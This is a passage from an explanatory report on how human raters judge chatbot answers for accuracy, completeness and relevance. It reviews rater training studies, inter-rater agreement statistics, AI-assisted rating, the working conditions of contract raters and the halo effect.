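|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | To recognise common biases, such as leniency | "Don't give high scores just to be kind." |
| Performance dimension training | What each dimension means | "Completeness covers both the reason and the remedy." |
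| Behavioural observation training | To notice and record what happened | "Underline each factual statement before scoring." |
| Frame-of-reference training | What performance earns each score | "This answer is a 3 for accuracy, and here is why." |

*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) gives the main results of that review and a later one. Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. The later review, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), covered over four times as many studies and found an improvement of 0.50. If raters' accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.83 raises that to about 80%.

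The smaller estimate is probably more reliable because it draws on more evidence. Roch and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from sample sizes, the number of results in each review and how researchers measured accuracy. Observation training also improved rating accuracy in the 1994 review, with an effect of 0.77, but researchers have studied it much less.

In these experiments, *accuracy* means how close a rater's scores are to those of experts. Researchers can measure that by distance or by correlation, and the two measures may favour different raters. Suppose experts and two trainees score four answers for completeness:

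| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average distance from experts | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Strict trainee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Cautious trainee | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

A strict trainee's scores can be further from the experts' on average than a cautious trainee's, yet still put the answers in exactly the right order. Roch and colleagues found that training didn't improve all measures of accuracy equally. One of the largest gains was in a correlational measure, which compares how raters and experts order people on each dimension. This is more encouraging for a project that ranks chatbots than for one that reports average scores.

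Warning raters about bias has worked less well than training them to rate accurately. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to training in accuracy, training about rating errors, both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Training about errors reduced the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score, but didn't improve accuracy. People who received both rated less accurately than those who received only accuracy training.

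One likely reason is that halo is usually inferred from similar scores across dimensions, and similar scores are sometimes correct. The semolina answer to the pasta question deserves a 1 for both completeness and relevance. A rater who has just heard a lecture on halo might raise one of those scores just to make them different.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues got a more favourable result from a combined programme. They divided 85 psychology students into five groups. Three groups each received a different kind of training, one received all three kinds, and one received none. The students watched videos of an office worker and rated the person's performance. The combined group's ratings of how well the worker did the tasks were closest to the experts'. The type of training made no difference to the students' ratings of helpful behaviour outside the worker's formal duties, but the combined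 programme improved these ratings in a further experiment with 42 employees. Each student group had only 15 to 19 people, so the results don't show that Pulakos was wrong about adding error training.

Essay marking is closer to rating answers, since the markers read text. Raczynski, Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 66 markers to train alone or in a group (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, 2015). All 66 then scored the same 50 essays, which experts had already scored. Training alone worked as well as the more expensive group sessions. Both methods used scored examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much better either was than no training. But it suggests that a small team could put its examples online instead of bringing everyone together.

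Results outside experiments are less impressive. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how clinicians judge trainees, describes the results of rater training as often disappointing. It suggests that trainers spend too much time on how to use the form and ignore raters' existing ideas of good performance. A chef who believes that good recipes should be short may know the form well and still give high completeness scores to answers that omit the reason. Frame-of-reference training is meant to make such beliefs explicit.

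### How long the gains last

Most researchers have tested raters within days or weeks of training. In *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays*, Sulsky and Day (1994) randomly assigned 150 people to frame-of-reference or minimal training. Some rated immediately and others two days later. The results depended on the delay and the measure of accuracy.

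Two later experiments used longer gaps. *Frame of reference rater training issues* reports that training can still improve accuracy after a two-week delay. In *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, Gorman and Rentsch (2016) tested people immediately after training and again after two weeks in which they hadn't used it. Trained raters' scores were closer to the experts' than untrained raters' scores were in the first test, and the benefits were still present in the second.

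Rosales Sánchez and colleagues included a test after a month, but repeated tests are hard to interpret. Their participants watched a short film and answered 155 questions about what had happened in it. Scores rose at each test, whatever kind of training the participants had received, perhaps because they had become better at the test. A team that measures its raters before and after training, with no untrained group for comparison, could easily mistake this kind of improvement for an effect of the training.

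These experiments give no estimate for a six-month project. Raters on a long project also keep rating, unlike the people in the two-week experiment. Regular practice may help them remember the standard, but without feedback it could also reinforce their mistakes.

### From judging staff to checking facts

Training should carry over best to decisions about how to use the scale, such as how many points to deduct for a missing remedy, or whether a sentence about semolina makes an answer slightly or mostly irrelevant. Raters can't look up the answers to these questions, so they have to learn the team's standard, much as managers learn what counts as good leadership. This argument applies to all of relevance, most of completeness, and the part of accuracy that depends on how serious an error is.

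Scored examples can teach a rater that a badly wrong boiling point earns a 3, but they won't help that rater notice that the 60 °C in the next answer is wrong, or that an answer about bread gives the wrong temperature for yeast. To catch such errors, raters need knowledge, sources and time to check. Training can teach them to look up every number, which is closer to observation training than to frame-of-reference training.

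Training could be less valuable for text because raters can reread a written answer, while people who rate a video have to remember what they saw. *Frame of reference rater training issues* found that trained raters recalled more behaviours, though not necessarily better-quality ones unless they had also had observation training. On the other hand, many facts have a definite answer that a team can use in its feedback, while the expert scores used in staff appraisal are opinions. The effect of 0.50 for staff appraisal is therefore a reason to expect some benefit for answer rating, but not an estimate of its size.

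### Raters of climate answers, with and without AI help

Bulian and colleagues show that trained raters with relevant degrees can still miss a lot. In autumn 2023 the researchers asked seven language models, all since superseded, 300 questions about climate change and requested answers of three or four sentences. Three people rated each answer by scoring their agreement with eight statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

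Four statements covered presentation: style, clarity, correct language and tone. The others covered accuracy, completeness, specificity and how well the answer conveyed scientific uncertainty. Specificity was mostly what other researchers call relevance, because the statement required an answer to address only what the question asked. Raters could also mark an answer down on specificity for being vague.

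Raters who gave a 1 or 2 had to choose a reason from a list, such as "self-contradictory" or "does not address the region the question asks about". A 3 needed no reason, so a rater in a hurry had an incentive to choose it. Raters could do quick searches but were instructed to choose "I don't know" instead of doing longer research, which limited how many factual errors they could confirm.

To find out how many faults the raters noticed, the researchers wrote 30 answers, each with one particular fault. Raters judged them with and without comments from GPT-4. It criticised each answer on every dimension and could quote passages from Wikipedia for the four dimensions about content.

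| Who noticed the fault | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three raters | 83% | 93% |
| At least two of three | 60% | 77% |
| All three | 33% | 43% |

When raters worked without help, a majority vote would have missed 12 of the 30 faults, even though every rater had passed the admission test. At least one rater noticed 25 of the 30. A team that cares more about catching errors than about avoiding false alarms could therefore check every fault that any rater reports, instead of taking a vote.

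The AI comments helped a majority find five more faults. But all 30 answers had a fault, so the test couldn't show how often the comments led raters to object to a good answer. One GPT-4 comment in the study shows how they could mislead raters. It criticized an answer about how much cows contribute to climate change for not mentioning ways to reduce emissions, which the question hadn't asked for. The rater judged the comment unhelpful, but someone who followed it would have marked the answer down for leaving out irrelevant information.

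The comments also had a large effect on scores. These are the averages for GPT-4's answers in three settings:

| Dimension | Raters who had never seen AI help | No AI help now, but seen in earlier work | With AI help | Gap between best and worst of seven models, with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 0.66 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.47 |

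Completeness ratings differed by 1.71 points between raters who had help and raters who had never seen it, more than three times the gap between the best and worst models. A difference between an assisted score from this study and an unassisted score from another would therefore reflect the rating procedures more than the models.

The middle column suggests that the comments acted as a form of training, because raters who had seen them earlier gave lower scores even without them. Bulian and colleagues read this as learning, since these raters also reported more faults. That is plausible, but the raters may also have learned to be harsher. Raters chose the complaint "not enough detail" in 61% of their judgements of GPT-4's answers, although the prompt had limited those answers to a few sentences. The researchers had no agreed correct scores for the ordinary answers and acknowledged that calibration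 was still an open issue.

### Checking raters after they start

The anaesthesiology study shows that written instructions and some practice may not be enough to make raters agree. Its two raters, each with more than ten years' experience teaching trainees, received a scoring guideline and a set of test responses for practice. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate for short answers (a kappa of 0.45) but almost absent for longer ones (−0.14 for accuracy and 0.16 for completeness).

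These figures understate how often the raters agreed, since both gave most of the longer answers full marks. But they suggest that when one rater took a point off, the other usually hadn't. The test responses were meant to familiarise the raters with the criteria, and the paper doesn't describe a round in which they compared scores and revised the rules. The raters raised the problem of errors in unrequested material in a debriefing, too late for a new rule to help.

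In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) kept checking their raters throughout the study. They were testing VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. It measures safety rather than factual accuracy, but their way of managing raters would suit either. Six licensed clinicians completed training and calibration, then rated 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

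After every 30 conversations, the researchers calculated agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 after the first 30, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. The second and third figures include the earlier conversations, so agreement on the later ones alone was probably nearer 0.75. The fall may be due to chance, since the margin of error for the first figure ran from 0.71 to 0.89.

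Differences between the chatbots, rather than drift, could also explain the fall in agreement. Each group of 30 conversations involved a different chatbot, and in practice rounds the clinicians had agreed less about chatbots that gave longer answers with more parts. If the later chatbots were harder to rate, agreement would have fallen even if the clinicians' standards hadn't changed. Mixing the chatbots within each group and repeating a few conversations from the first group in the last would have separated these explanations. Bentley and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much drift there would have been without the feedback.

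They settled disagreements by majority vote. Of the 450 sets of three ratings, 336 were unanimous, 113 split two to one, and one split three ways and was decided by the psychologist on the panel. The psychologist was outvoted in only seven of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if each panel member had been equally likely to be outvoted. The other panel members were counsellors and family therapists, and this pattern is a good reason to check their dissenting scores to see whether they need more practice with particular items.

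The most common disagreement was between the best and worst ratings, partly because the scoring rule based the whole rating on the most serious fault. A clinician who missed that fault could give "best practice" to a conversation that a colleague rated "high potential for harm". More training might help raters find such faults, but only a different rule would reduce how much missing one changes the rating.

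### Working conditions of commercial raters

Companies that develop language models need far more ratings than a panel of six can provide, and they often buy them from contractors. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked on data for language models. They found that data quality was a top priority, but that there was little consensus about what it was or how to evaluate it. It is hard for contractors to rate consistently if their clients haven't agreed on a standard.

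In *Think About an LLM Like a Toddler*, Stelmaszak, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew on 372 pages of documents and interviews with 70 people who trained language models at nine companies. They concluded that the dimensions of quality are "enacted in practice", meaning that the standard for a good answer develops partly through the work of people and software. Anna and Ben's rule about unrequested material is a small example. If nobody writes such rules down, later readers may misread the scores, because a 4 may mean something different in March than it did in January.

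Google publishes the instructions for its search raters, who must pass a test on them. The instructions run to well over 100 pages and have separate scales for the quality of a page and for how well a result meets the searcher's needs. But detailed instructions are of limited use if raters have no time to apply them. Alba (2023), in Bloomberg's *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated*, reported that contractors rating the chatbot's answers had as little as three minutes for some of them. Under their guidelines, they were to judge misleading content from their current knowledge or a quick web search, and didn't need to do a rigorous fact check when rating helpfulness.

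Three minutes is too short to check an answer with ten figures, though it may be enough to look up one boiling point. The experts Xu and colleagues hired took at least 15 minutes per question.

Contractors may also have to rate answers on subjects they don't know. In TechCrunch's *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise*, Rollet (2024) reported that GlobalLogic, a company that supplied raters to Google, had changed its instructions. Raters could previously skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. The new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Google said that the ratings didn't directly affect its algorithms, and that raters also judged style and format.

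The new rule is reasonable for those other judgements, because someone without medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is clear or keeps to the question. It works badly for accuracy and completeness unless the note stays attached to the score, because an average gives a guess from a rater who doesn't know the subject as much weight as a judgement from one who does. The "I don't know" option in the climate study avoids this by leaving the score blank.

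Time pressure can undermine adjudication too. Bansal (2025), in The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, interviewed a rater whose time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, for answers of around 500 words. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their score. The company would then record agreement, even though the rater who gave way may have been the one who had checked the facts.

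## How far raters agree and why they disagree

Published agreement figures for hand ratings range from below zero to almost 1. They depend partly on which dimension the raters scored, but more on the task, the raters, how much the answers differed and which statistic the researchers chose.

### Agreement by dimension

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, paid online workers to read an article, a question about it and an answer, usually written by a language model. Five workers labelled each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all information. When the researchers merged the last three labels into "incomplete", Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.33. The workers chose "complete" 67% of the time, so two of them would match on about 56% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.33 means that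 they matched on about 70%. This gain over chance is modest given that the workers had the whole article, but they still had to decide which parts of it the answer needed.

In *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, Su, Li and colleagues (2022) asked computer science researchers and students to score two systems' answers to 50 questions, with three people scoring each answer. The raters could check facts on the web and against a reference answer. Kappa was 0.47 ("moderate") on which system's answer was more correct and 0.33 ("fair") on which was more relevant. But the instructions defined relevance as the amount of information relevant to the question, so an incomplete answer would score lower too, and the 0.33 partly measures agreement on completeness.

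Su and colleagues also tested two components of their system by comparing answers produced with and without each one. Kappa fell to 0.06 and 0.08 for correctness, and to 0.12 and 0.16 for relevance. Agreement on fluency stayed above 0.5, so the raters were still paying attention. The answers were probably so similar in content that the raters had little basis for telling them apart. Agreement was also lower on correctness than on relevance, the reverse of the first result.

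In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists scored computer-written reports on chest X-rays from 1 to 5 and agreed slightly more about completeness than about accuracy. The average correlation between two radiologists' scores was 0.56 for completeness and 0.52 for accuracy, but correlations varied much more than that from pair to pair. One pair had the highest correlation of all six on completeness (0.66) and the lowest on accuracy (0.46), so two people who agree about one dimension may not agree about another. The X-ray also helped the radiologists judge completeness, since it shows most of what a full report should mention. The doctors in the Vanderbilt study had no such aid, and they agreed less about completeness than about accuracy.

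Agreement can be far higher when the task is narrow. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, had three graduate students mark answers to short factual questions as true or false against reference answers. They calculated kappa separately for five models on five sets of questions, and it was above 0.93 in 23 of 25 cases. The students' instructions were to mark an answer false if it left out anything essential, so nobody had to decide whether a fault belonged to accuracy or completeness.

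The highest agreement figures for longer answers come from Hang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*. A physician and a senior nurse, each with over ten years' experience with the disease, scored 90 chatbot answers on six measures. They had trained on every measure, practised on ten answers and used clinical guidelines as their reference. The intraclass correlation was between 0.83 and 0.86 on every measure, even in its strict form, which assesses absolute agreement for a single rater.

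The preparation may well have helped, but these figures mostly describe agreement on total scores. One of the measures sums six 0-to-5 scores, for accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness. If the physician takes two points off an answer for accuracy and the nurse takes two off for completeness, both give it 28 out of 30 and their totals agree perfectly. The three chatbots' median totals on this measure were also well apart (20, 22 and 25.5), so the raters could reach a high correlation largely by noticing which chatbot gave fuller answers.

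| Study | Raters per answer | Statistic | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 5 online workers | Fleiss' kappa | | 0.33 | |
| Su and colleagues, two different systems | 3 computer scientists | Fleiss' kappa on preferences | 0.47 | | 0.33 |
| Su and colleagues, versions of one system | 3 computer scientists | Fleiss' kappa on preferences | 0.06 and 0.08 | | 0.12 and 0.16 |
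| Liu and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Average correlation | 0.52 | 0.56 | |
| Badshah and Sajjad | 3 graduate students | Fleiss' kappa | Above 0.93 in 23 of 25 cases | | |
| Hang and colleagues | 2 clinicians | Intraclass correlation | 0.83 to 0.86, mostly for totals | | |

The statistics in different rows aren't comparable. A correlation, for example, is unaffected when one rater is consistently stricter than another, while kappa and the version of the intraclass correlation used here are affected. Within rows, neither accuracy nor completeness consistently has higher agreement.

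### One panel, four levels of agreement

A study of advice about medicines shows how much agreement can vary when the raters and the answers stay the same. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 consecutive questions that medical staff had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany, nearly all about particular patients. The centre's physicians had already answered them, and the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5, which has long since been replaced.

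Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience then read both answers to each question, labelled A and B in random order. The most experienced was a specialist in clinical pharmacology.

| Question to the doctors | 1 year | 4 years | 23 years | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? (times they chose the physicians', out of 70) | 69 | 68 | 70 | 0.94 |
| How good is the information, from 1 to 5? (median for physicians / chatbot) | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 0.79 |
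| Does the answer contain a factual error? (physicians' / chatbot's answers flagged, out of 70 each) | 4 / 32 | 5 / 23 | 12 / 39 | 0.49 |
| How good is the language, from 1 to 5? (median for physicians / chatbot) | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 3 | −0.16 |

The doctors almost always agreed on which answer was better but often disagreed about whether an answer contained an error. The specialist flagged 51 of the 140 answers and the doctor with four years' experience flagged 28, so the two must have disagreed on at least 23. Given the doctors' totals, an alpha of 0.49 means that the three were not unanimous on 43 answers, so they flagged different answers as well as different numbers of them.

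The specialist probably noticed errors that the others missed. Another cause, evident from the doctors' comments, was that they sometimes counted an omission as an error. Two colleagues who had not rated the answers picked out the most serious mistakes in the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers. All three of the physicians' mistakes were omissions, such as failing to mention that ramipril, a blood pressure drug, can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone who also takes potassium. ChatGPT's were false statements, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Nobody checked every marked error afterwards, so the specialist's higher count could reflect better knowledge, a broader idea of what an error is, or both.

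The alpha for language was below zero, which means the doctors disagreed more than chance would predict. The specialist gave the physicians' answers a median score of 4 and the chatbot's a 3, while the least experienced doctor gave them a 5 and a 4. Both doctors rated the physicians' answers one point higher than the chatbot's, but the specialist scored both sets a point lower.

Even the alpha of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', and each doctor correctly identified which answers were the chatbot's in at least 69 of 70 cases. If all three distrusted chatbots, they would have agreed on the better answer without reading closely. The wide gap in quality also makes the 0.79 easier to reach, because the doctors could achieve most of that agreement by scoring one group of answers high and the other low.

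### When nearly every answer gets the same verdict

Kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree. In the earlier example, 90% agreement gave a kappa of 0.80, with yes and no equally common. Suppose instead that most of the answers are good:

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters still agree on 90 answers out of 100. But each now says yes 90% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the answers. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

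Badshah and Sajjad's annotators produced almost the same contrast with real answers from a DeepSeek model. On a set of questions where the model got about 60% right, they agreed on 92% of its answers, and kappa was 0.89. On another set, where it got about 94% right, they agreed on 90%, and kappa was 0.46.

The extreme case is in *ragR*, whose two annotators agreed on 29 of 30 statements about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* but had a kappa of zero. One annotator accepted all 30 statements. Accepting every statement unread would also have matched the other annotator 29 times, so the agreement was no higher than kappa's estimate of chance.

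The way researchers record the votes can have the same effect. The formula gives the Hannover doctors' alpha of 0.94 if each answer is recorded as preferred or not preferred, which makes the two categories equally common. If the researchers had recorded the same votes as "physician" or "chatbot", 207 of the 210 would have been "physician", and alpha would have been about −0.01.

One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, with $\pi$ as the average share of yes verdicts, the estimate is

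$$\text{chance} = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

The chance agreement used in AC1 shrinks as one verdict becomes more common. In the table above, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For the 30 statements about Alice, AC1 is 0.97.

AC1 is closer to what most people mean by agreement, but the low kappa is also useful. The two raters in the table each rejected ten answers, but only five of those were the same. This is probably acceptable for a team that wants an average score, but not for one looking for faulty answers, because either rater working alone would miss half of the answers the other would reject. Such a team should report how often its raters agreed on the faulty answers, and include enough faulty answers in its tests to measure this properly.

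### Sorting the causes

Differences in agreement can arise by chance alone. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers with five hours' training judged whether chatbots recommended particular tests and treatments for back pain that spreads to the leg. Kappa was 0.84 for Perplexity's answers and 0.54 for ChatGPT-4o's. There were just nine questions, and the difference of 0.30 is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may well be due to chance rather than to ChatGPT-4o's advice being harder to interpret.

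When the disagreement is real, the reason is rarely clear from the scores alone. A 5 and a 3 for accuracy could mean that one rater missed an error, or that both saw it and only one thought it mattered. Written reasons can distinguish these cases. The table gives reasons that two raters might write about the pasta answer with the false boiling point.

| Cause | One rater | The other rater | What would help |
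|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error | "It's about 90 °C, not 60 °C." | "Everything is correct." | Looking up every figure |
| Differing expertise | "Water can't boil at 60 °C at that height." | "I don't know the figure, but it sounds right." | A reference answer or a better-qualified rater |
| Unclear definition | "The wrong figure lowers accuracy." | "The wrong figure spoils the explanation, so I lowered completeness." | A rule for which score each fault affects |
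| No agreed full answer | "It should say how much longer to boil the pasta." | "It has the reason and the remedy, so nothing is missing." | A list of required points |
| Different use of the scale | "One serious error, so 3." | "One serious error, so 2." | Scored examples |
| Tiredness | "The temperature is wrong." (on Monday morning) | "Fine." (the same rater, late on Friday) | Shorter sessions and repeated answers |
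| Difference of opinion | "A cook doesn't need the figure." | "Somebody will copy that figure." | Choosing a reader, or reporting both views |

Missed errors and gaps in expertise are mistakes, and better evidence should reduce them. Unclear definitions, missing lists of required points and different uses of the scale are faults in the instructions, and calibration can expose them before the main rating begins. Differences of opinion may remain however good the raters and instructions are. Forcing the climber and the guidebook writer to agree on how serious a wrong temperature is would raise kappa but hide that the error matters to only one of them.

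Wadhwa and colleagues had their workers write reasons for their ratings. In one case, five workers disagreed over whether an answer lacked major or minor information. Several of them noticed that the answer didn't mention that some Sherpas might not return, but they rated this omission differently.

The researchers then used the workers' explanations to put their judgements on one scale. They gave GPT-4 each worker's label and explanation, along with a rubric for scoring completeness from 0 to 100. For example, a missing minor detail lowered the score by 5 to 30 points, and a missing major part lowered it by at least 40. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgements, and GPT-4's scores were closer to theirs with the rubric than without it. With this method, a team can change the rubric later without asking anyone to reread the answers.

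Agreement between the workers stayed about the same after the rescaling. It should have risen if they had differed only in how they used the labels. Wadhwa and colleagues see the disagreement as evidence of genuine subjectivity, and some of it probably is. But the method left the labels "complete" and "missing all" unchanged, and those made up 85% of the total. A worker who overlooked a gap and called the answer complete would therefore still disagree with everyone who had found the gap.

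Written reasons also don't distinguish a rater who missed an error from one who noticed it and considered it trivial, because neither writes anything about it. The simplest way to find out is to show each rater the other's reason after both have recorded their scores. "I didn't see that" suggests a missed error, while "I saw it, but it doesn't matter" suggests a problem with the instructions or a difference of opinion. Reasons take time to write, so a large project could ask for them only when two raters' scores differ by at least two points.

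### What averaging can and can't fix

If raters' mistakes are independent, averaging several scores cancels many of them out. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for the size of this effect. If one rater's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ similar raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67, and the average of five has (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77. Each additional rater helps less, and reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters. Training that raised a single rater's reliability from 0.4 to 0.6 would bring three raters to 0.82, so better instructions can cost less than hiring more raters.

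If 0.52 is roughly the reliability of one radiologist's accuracy scores in Liu and colleagues' study, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the average of all four radiologists' scores. That may be good enough for comparing reports, although any one radiologist's score would still be a poor guide to what the others thought.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. Each score can be written as

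$$\text{score} = \text{right score} + \text{shared error} + \text{rater's own error}$$

Averaging more raters' scores tends to cancel out their individual errors but doesn't reduce an error they share. If five raters all believe the false boiling point and give the pasta answer a 5 for accuracy instead of a 3, the average is 5, and it would still be 5 with five hundred such raters. Shared errors can't be detected with the Spearman-Brown formula because any consistent difference between answers counts as reliable, so raters who all gave higher accuracy scores to longer answers would look very reliable.

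A majority vote has the same weakness, and it can also discard a correct minority judgement, as with the climate raters. If both less experienced doctors in Hannover missed an error that the specialist found, the answer would count as error-free.

Averaging also treats a difference of opinion as a mistake. If the climber gives the answer with the false figure a 5 and the guidebook writer gives it a 3, the average is 4, which matches neither reader's opinion.

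### Can rankings survive disagreement?

Evaluators often only want to know which system is best, which may not require raters to agree closely on each answer. Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at NIST, argued this for search engines in 2000. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), Voorhees collected relevance judgements from three people for each of 50 search topics, and the overlap between judges ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. Overlap is the number of documents that both judges marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. If two judges each mark ten documents and have six in common, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

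Despite this, the ranking of the search systems barely changed when Voorhees scored them using different people's judgements. A strict judge lowers every system's score, usually by a similar amount, and odd decisions about single documents tend to even out over 50 topics.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) repeated the test on a newer collection with shorter documents, four grades of relevance and no descriptions of what the searcher wanted. The new judges' ratings again put the systems in much the same order. But some systems scored substantially lower under the new judgements, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the original judges' interpretation of the queries. Some systems did as well as people who ranked the documents by hand, and beyond that point a higher score may only mean that a system matches one group of judges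 more closely.

The ranking was less stable in a test of searching across languages. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports that a second person judged 28 combinations of topic and language, and it compares the two resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was at least 0.83 on every measure for Chinese documents, so more than 90% of pairs kept their order. The lowest values, for measures of recall, were just over 0.50, so about a quarter of pairs switched places. The paper notes that the small number of combinations adds random variation.

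Voorhees's argument applies to chatbots as long as raters' habits affect every chatbot alike. Suppose Anna takes off two points for a missing detail and none for padding, while Ben does the opposite. Ben will rank a chatbot that gives short answers above a long-winded one, Anna will rank it below, and adding questions won't make their rankings agree. The argument is also weakest for nearly equal systems, such as the versions Su and colleagues compared, and these are often the ones a developer most needs to tell apart.

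Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is stable. Percentages of answers rated faulty, like those in the public audits, depend on how strict the raters are.

### Repeating published evaluations

A more demanding test is to repeat a whole evaluation with new raters. In *Non-repeatable experiments and non-reproducible results* (2023), Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues estimated that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations in language technology from the published information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help. When researchers did repeat an evaluation, the scores and conclusions often differed from the original ones.

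In the same year, Belz and colleagues described their search for experiments to repeat in *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*. They found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected. Shimorina and Belz designed a datasheet for human evaluations that addresses the missing information, though it can't correct a flawed experiment.

The ReproHum project has organised repeats of rating studies in other laboratories. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checkers' verdicts. For each of 40 claims, raters ranked three explanations by coverage, which is close to completeness. One explanation was the reference text and two came from computer models. The new rankings differed slightly from the old ones but supported the same main conclusions about the models.

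That result is encouraging for completeness, which raters in other studies have found hard to judge consistently. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because the raters only had to put three explanations in order. They could have repeated the original ranking while disagreeing about how much any explanation left out.

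## Whether raters keep the three dimensions apart

Two raters can agree closely on accuracy, completeness and relevance without judging the three separately. If both give an answer a 5 on every scale because it seems good overall, they agree perfectly on each dimension.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that people who rated someone on several qualities tended to give high scores on all of them if they thought well of that person in general. He called this the halo effect. One piece of evidence was a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices, which seemed far too high.

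Raters of answers can do the same. A rater who notices the false boiling point in the pasta answer may stop trusting the writer and take a point off completeness too, even though the answer gives both the reason and the remedy. A polished style can instead increase the rater's trust and raise the scores.

Thorndike judged by common sense alone how high the correlation should have been, and clever teachers may really speak more clearly. Accuracy and completeness may also go together in answers, because a writer who knows a subject well makes fewer mistakes and leaves less out. A high correlation is therefore a reason to suspect a halo effect, but it doesn't prove one.

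### A test for separate dimensions

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a better test. Researchers measure several traits by several methods, then check whether two measures of the same trait correlate more than measures of different traits. For hand ratings, each rater can count as a method. If the raters keep the dimensions apart, Anna's accuracy scores should correlate more with Ben's accuracy scores than with her own completeness scores.

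The correlations below are invented to show a pass and a failure.

| Scores compared | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's accuracy and Ben's accuracy | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Anna's completeness and Ben's completeness | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Anna's accuracy and Anna's completeness | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Anna's accuracy and Ben's completeness | 0.25 | 0.38 |

In the second column, Anna's completeness score for an answer predicts her accuracy score better than Ben's accuracy score does. The last row helps to explain why. Anna's general impression of an answer can't affect Ben's scores, so the drop from 0.75 to 0.38 roughly indicates how much each rater's own halo effect contributes.

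Ratings of people have often failed this test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the ratings in a large 1937 study of halo generally failed it. In another study, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 aspects. The two sets of ratings matched each other better than they matched ratings of other aspects for only one aspect, and that correlation was just 0.29.

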